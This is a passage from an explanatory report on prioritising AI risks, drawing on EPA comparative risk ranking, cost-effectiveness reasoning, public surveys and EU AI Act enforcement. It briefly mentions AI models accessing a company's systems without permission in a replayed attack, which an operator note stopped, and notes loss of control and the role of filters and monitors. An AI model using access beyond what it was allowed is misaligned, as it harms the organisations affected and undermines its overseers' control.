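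Incident records can't be used to check much of the rest of the top five. Power centralisation and competitive dynamics develop through thousands of business and government decisions, none of which is an "incident" on its own. The same is true of unemployment and much of the environmental harm from data centres. A low incident count in these categories is therefore weak evidence of low harm. A record without catastrophes also can't show whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%, because a short record would probably contain none in either case.

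### Public worry about AI

Public surveys use another set of questions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reviews surveys in which most American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People worry particularly about biased decisions, misuse of personal data, job losses and inaccurate information. Chapman University's survey of American fears also includes AI harming the political process and the economy.

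Some of these worries have fairly close counterparts in the Delphi study:

| Public worry | Closest expert category | Position in the expert study |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | False information | 5th by mean severity |
| Harm to the political process | Disinformation and influence | 3rd among top concerns |
| Job losses, harm to the economy | Inequality and unemployment | 11% chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
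| Misuse of personal data | Loss of privacy | Outside the top five on both lists |
| Biased decisions | Discrimination | Outside the top five on both lists |

The public and the experts agree that false information, political manipulation and economic disruption are serious. They seem to differ most over privacy and bias, which are prominent in the public surveys but absent from the top of both expert lists. This may be partly because people can experience a privacy violation or an unfair decision themselves. The severity scale is a less likely explanation, because a privacy breach affecting more than a million people is classed as severe.

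Several expert categories have no clear match in these surveys. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and dangerous capabilities are abstract, and interviewers would have to explain them first. Their absence from a survey doesn't mean the public is unconcerned. People who fear AI "harming the political process" might be thinking of disinformation, surveillance or a few companies gaining too much power, which the experts treated as separate risks.

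Worry about AI also partly reflects how worried a person is in general. Rafe and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted them into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group, 42.8%, were "concerned pragmatists", and another 29.1% were in "extreme alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members thought local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving were. AI can hardly have caused their views on drunk driving, so a general tendency to see danger, or a broader worldview, is a more likely explanation.

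This tendency affects the level of the public's ratings more than their order, because someone who is anxious about everything may still fear some things more than others. To compare the order properly, researchers would need to give the public and the experts the same list and descriptions of AI risks, and ask both groups for probabilities as well as worries. When Rocks and colleagues showed the English public 12 environmental risks side by side, people ranked them much as the experts had. The Delphi study's 24 definitions would be a reasonable starting point, but researchers would first need to rewrite them for readers unfamiliar with terms such as "misalignment".

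## From a ranking of harms to a list of priorities

Even if the public and the experts agreed on the order of AI risks, a government would still not know where to spend its money first. A ranking by expected harm shows how large each problem is, but not how much of it anyone can remove or at what cost.

### Harm averted per unit of spending

To set priorities, officials need to compare measures as well as hazards. A simple way is to calculate

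$$\text{harm averted per dollar} = \frac{H \times r}{C}$$

where $H$ is the hazard's expected harm with present controls, $r$ is the share of it that a measure would avert, and $C$ is what the measure costs.

Suppose one hazard is expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year and another 100. Spending $10 million on the larger hazard would prevent 1% of its deaths, or 10. Spending the same amount on the smaller hazard would prevent 50% of its deaths, or 50. The smaller hazard should get the money, although it does only a tenth of the harm. The larger one should come first only if $10 million could prevent more than 5% of its deaths.

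The answer can change after the first $10 million, because the cheapest measures usually get used up. Suppose further spending would avert these numbers of deaths:

| | Larger hazard | Smaller hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 10 | 50 |
| Second $10 million | 10 | 8 |
| Third $10 million | 10 | 2 |

A government with $30 million would avert 30 deaths by spending it all on the larger hazard and 60 by spending it all on the smaller one. The best split, $10 million on the smaller hazard and $20 million on the larger, would avert 70.

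A measure can also reduce several hazards at once. Replacing a toxic solvent with a harmless one protects factory workers, the air and the groundwater, so analysts should add up all three benefits before dividing by the cost. If they considered each hazard separately, they might reject the new solvent because no single benefit justified the cost.

The size of a hazard still matters, especially when no good remedy exists yet. Suppose $10 million of research has a 10% chance of finding a cheap way to avert 60% of the larger hazard's deaths. The expected benefit is 60 deaths averted a year, better than anything in the table. The same research on the smaller hazard would avert an expected 6 a year. A ranking by expected harm is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look for new remedies, even when it doesn't help much in choosing which existing ones to fund.

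### The EPA's rankings and its budget

The EPA's cancer group warned in 1987 that its list did not set regulatory priorities. Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official, repeated the point in *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of EPA Journal, and added that managers also had to consider timing, urgency, feasibility, and the money and effort available in a given year. In the same issue, Al Alm, a former deputy head of the agency, wrote that managers must ultimately rank the potential for *reducing* risk, since a moderately high risk may be cheap to reduce and a higher one very expensive.

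The agency's science advisers had built this idea into their 1990 report, *Reducing Risk*. They wanted the EPA to compare the risks, find out whether it had cost-effective ways to reduce them, and then choose the most cost-effective ones. They accepted that budgets need not be exactly proportional to risk, because some risks cost relatively little to reduce. They also suggested 60 options for 13 environmental problems, with criteria for choosing among them that included cost, speed, likelihood of success and whether a measure would just move pollution from one place to another.

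The advisers sorted ecological problems only into high, medium and low risk, without ranking them within each group. For human health, they named four problems for which the data best supported a high rank, and they doubted that anyone could yet rank health risks accurately. But they did not think uncertainty was always a reason to delay action. They compared acting early on severe, long-lasting problems to paying an insurance premium.

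In 1990 the advisers found little correlation between what the EPA spent on each problem and the risk that problem posed. Alm thought the 1987 study had done little to change the agency's priorities. In 1991 Henry Habicht, the EPA's deputy head, reported in EPA Journal that every programme office had written a four-year plan directed at high-risk problems, and that such planning had guided the budget request for 1992. In later testimony, the EPA said it had considered comparative risk in several exercises for raising or cutting budgets, and that its research office used risk information when ranking research topics each year.

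These accounts come from the agency and mostly describe procedures. They are decent evidence that officials considered risk when planning, but weak evidence that the agency moved large sums. As a counterexample, Senator Joseph Lieberman noted that the EPA had published a strategy for reducing exposure to lead, which he considered the most significant environmental risk to American children, but then asked for only $4 million to carry it out in 1992. The agency also had little freedom to shift spending. According to Peter Guerrero of GAO, its budget had been essentially level for a decade, while it faced hundreds of congressional deadlines.

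### What the state projects changed

States had more freedom to experiment, though their budgets were also hard to reallocate. Ken Jones (1997), in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, drew on seven years of experience with state and local projects. In most of them, participants planned to rank the risks first and study the cost and feasibility of reducing them later. The later study was usually less rigorous, so participants knew how serious the problems were but not where additional money would do the most good, and they tended to abandon the attempt to set priorities.

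The rankings also competed with legislatures' budgets and with programmes that agencies had built up over decades. Even in Washington State and Seattle, where leaders used their political influence to adjust priorities after a ranking, Jones found that resources did not shift from a low-risk issue to a high-risk one. This finding is fairly convincing because Jones supported such projects and had no obvious reason to understate their effect.

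Later in the article, Jones cites many examples of agencies shifting resources, which seems to contradict this. But the examples are mostly of new activity, and none of them involved taking money from a lower-risk problem. Ohio's governor directed $500,000 to environmental education, and a project on Virginia's Elizabeth River led to a wetland restoration and a field test of a way to clean polluted sediment.

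Rankings may have been more useful when budgets fell. Minard, writing in Resources, reports that Washington's Department of Ecology used its ranking project to choose cuts that would do the least damage, instead of cutting every programme equally. Minard gives no figures for the harm this avoided.

Participants in a north-east Ohio project took a different approach after ranking the risks, and looked for problems on which no government agency was taking the lead. This is a sensible way to find easy measures, because they are more likely to remain available when nobody has worked on a problem. It is only a rough guide, though, since agencies may also avoid a problem because they can do nothing about it.

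### The "worst things first" debate

Supporters of risk-based priorities argued that people die when money goes to small risks while large ones remain. Representative Don Ritter endorsed a "worst first" policy in EPA Journal. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA when it published the 1987 study, argued that treating everything as a priority means having no priorities. Representative J. Roy Rowland added that without risk analysis, government may ignore important problems that bring politicians no reward.

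Senator Steve Symms compared the policy to paying off the loan with the highest interest rate first. His comparison supports ranking by harm averted per dollar rather than by total harm. Suppose someone owes $100,000 at 3% and $5,000 at 20%. The larger loan costs $3,000 a year in interest and the smaller one $1,000, so "worst first" would mean starting with the larger loan. But repaying $1,000 of the larger loan saves $30 a year, while repaying $1,000 of the smaller one saves $200.

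Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, feared that ranking would turn into triage, with the top few problems getting all the attention. Mott also objected that a risk assessment doesn't account for whether a new technology could prevent the harm entirely. Both are good objections to a list ordered by harm alone, but they are much weaker against a list ordered by harm averted per dollar, which can put a small hazard first if it has a cheap remedy. *Assessing the status of risk-based approaches*, a study of environmental spending by US federal agencies, calls this kind of change a move from "worst first" to "results first".

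Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, made a different case for prevention. Analysts can measure the risk from pollution that already exists, but not from a chemical that nobody has made yet. A budget based on measured risks may therefore neglect cheap ways to stop new problems, such as a quick test for whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. In *Worst things first?*, a book about the debate, the biologist Barry Commoner also proposed prevention as an alternative to risk-based priorities.

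In principle, prevention can go into the same calculation. Suppose that screening new chemicals costs $2 million a year and has a 1% chance of stopping one that would kill 2,000 people. Screening then averts 20 expected deaths, or 10 per $1 million, which is twice the rate of the best measure in the table above. But successful screening leaves no deaths to count, so the 1% and the 2,000 have to come from judgement. Goldstein's objection is therefore strong against using only hazards with good data, and *Reducing Risk* made much the same point when it recommended prevention as the preferred way to reduce risk.

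Justice is harder to include. In *Unequal Environmental Protection*, Bullard (1994) called for government decisions to incorporate environmental justice. Suppose one measure would avert 50 deaths across the country, while another, at the same cost, would avert 40 in a neighbourhood that already has many polluting factories. Officials would choose the second measure if they gave each death in the neighbourhood more than 1.25 times the usual weight. They can calculate that threshold, but not whether it is right to give those deaths the extra weight.

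The costs can also be shared unfairly. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who favoured ranking, pointed out that Appalachian coal miners would pay far more than the average citizen for a reduction in acid rain. A calculation of total dollars would not show this difference.

Senator David Durenberger argued that environmental problems do not compete for a fixed sum of money. Congress had funded Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, with a new tax on chemicals rather than by closing other programmes. Abolishing Superfund would therefore not automatically release money to protect the ozone layer. Durenberger was probably right about the long run, but he conceded that the EPA does face some trade-offs when it prepares a yearly budget. Staff time and political attention are also limited, even when a tax funds the programme.

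Durenberger also thought the rankings undervalued groundwater. An average glass of American groundwater fell as rain 200 years earlier, so today's pollution may not reach anyone's tap for generations. This is a fair criticism of a ranking based on present illness. A ranking covering a longer period could include the later harm, but its estimates would be much less certain.

According to the publisher's summary, Finkel and Golding's *Worst Things First?* reveals surprising limits to using risk assessment to fine-tune policy. That seems the right lesson from the debate. Risk estimates can show that a large problem has been neglected, but small differences between them should rarely decide where money goes.

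### Hazards that controls keep small

A hazard may rank low only because its controls work, as the scrubber does in the invented town's warehouse. William Reilly, who ran the EPA in 1991, stressed in EPA Journal that both the 1987 study and *Reducing Risk* assumed that existing programmes would continue. Frank Mirer of the United Auto Workers union worried that officials would nevertheless use new priorities as an excuse to drop old protections.

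Before cutting a programme, officials need to estimate the harm that would return. Suppose a $10 million inspection programme keeps deaths from a hazard at 5 a year, and there would be 85 without it. The hazard ranks far below the two in the table, but ending the inspections would cause 80 more deaths a year, while spending the money elsewhere would prevent at most 50.

The same estimate can justify a cut. If only 7 people a year would die without inspections, the programme prevents 2 deaths a year and the money would do more good elsewhere. A hazard can rank low in either case, so a low rank is a reason to study what the programme achieves.

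### Priorities among AI risks

Like the state projects, the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks did not measure tractability, meaning how much of each risk people could remove for a given effort. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were about ten percentage points lower with cost-effective mitigations, both for competitive dynamics and for dangerous capabilities. If the mitigations cost $20 billion for one risk and $2 billion for the other, and the catastrophes were equally bad, the cheaper set would avert about ten times as much harm per dollar. The study has no cost figures, so readers can't tell from it which risk should come first.

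The "business as usual" ranking also assumed that existing safeguards would stay in place, so a low rank for a risk does not mean that an AI company could safely remove the filters or monitors that guard against it.

Some AI hazards may be very easy to remedy. For example, when Anthropic replayed an attack on a real company, a note from the operator forbidding access was enough to stop the model every time. Such a note might not work as well elsewhere, but it takes so little effort that companies could reasonably adopt it before anyone settles how accidental break-ins rank among AI risks.

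To turn the Delphi ranking into priorities, researchers could ask experts about specific measures instead of general mitigations. For each measure, the experts would identify who has to act and estimate its cost and how much it would reduce each of the 24 risks. Better protection against theft of AI models, for example, might reduce the risks from both cyberattacks and weapons. Who has to act matters because a single company can write clearer instructions for its models but can't end a race between companies on its own.

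### What AI standards and laws ask for

Risk standards mostly cover how to estimate and evaluate risks, and leave organisations to decide how to spend their money. ISO 31000 is an international standard that gives organisations of any kind guidance on managing risk. Its 2018 edition recommends that they analyse each risk, compare it with criteria they have chosen, and weigh the benefits of a remedy against its cost and effort. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. Touzet and colleagues consider the standard less relevant to advanced AI because of this definition, and because much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the company.

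The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. It calls for the most urgent attention to the risks that an organisation judges highest, which is close to "worst first". But it also calls for prioritising responses by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods. This is closer to harm averted per dollar, though the framework does not require anyone to calculate it.

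The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, is more specific. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced of these models. Companies that sign it agree to model how serious harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may express the estimates in numbers or words, and they may use a risk matrix despite its faults. The code doesn't require them to rank the risks against one another.

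Signatories must also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A company could meet this requirement and still spend most of its safety budget on a risk it can barely reduce.

The code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine model providers, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Companies with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical,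 biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These examples omit competitive dynamics and power centralisation, which are both in the Delphi study's top five. That may be reasonable for a law about individual companies' duties, but it leaves those risks to governments.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI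 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, require estimating and evaluating the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.
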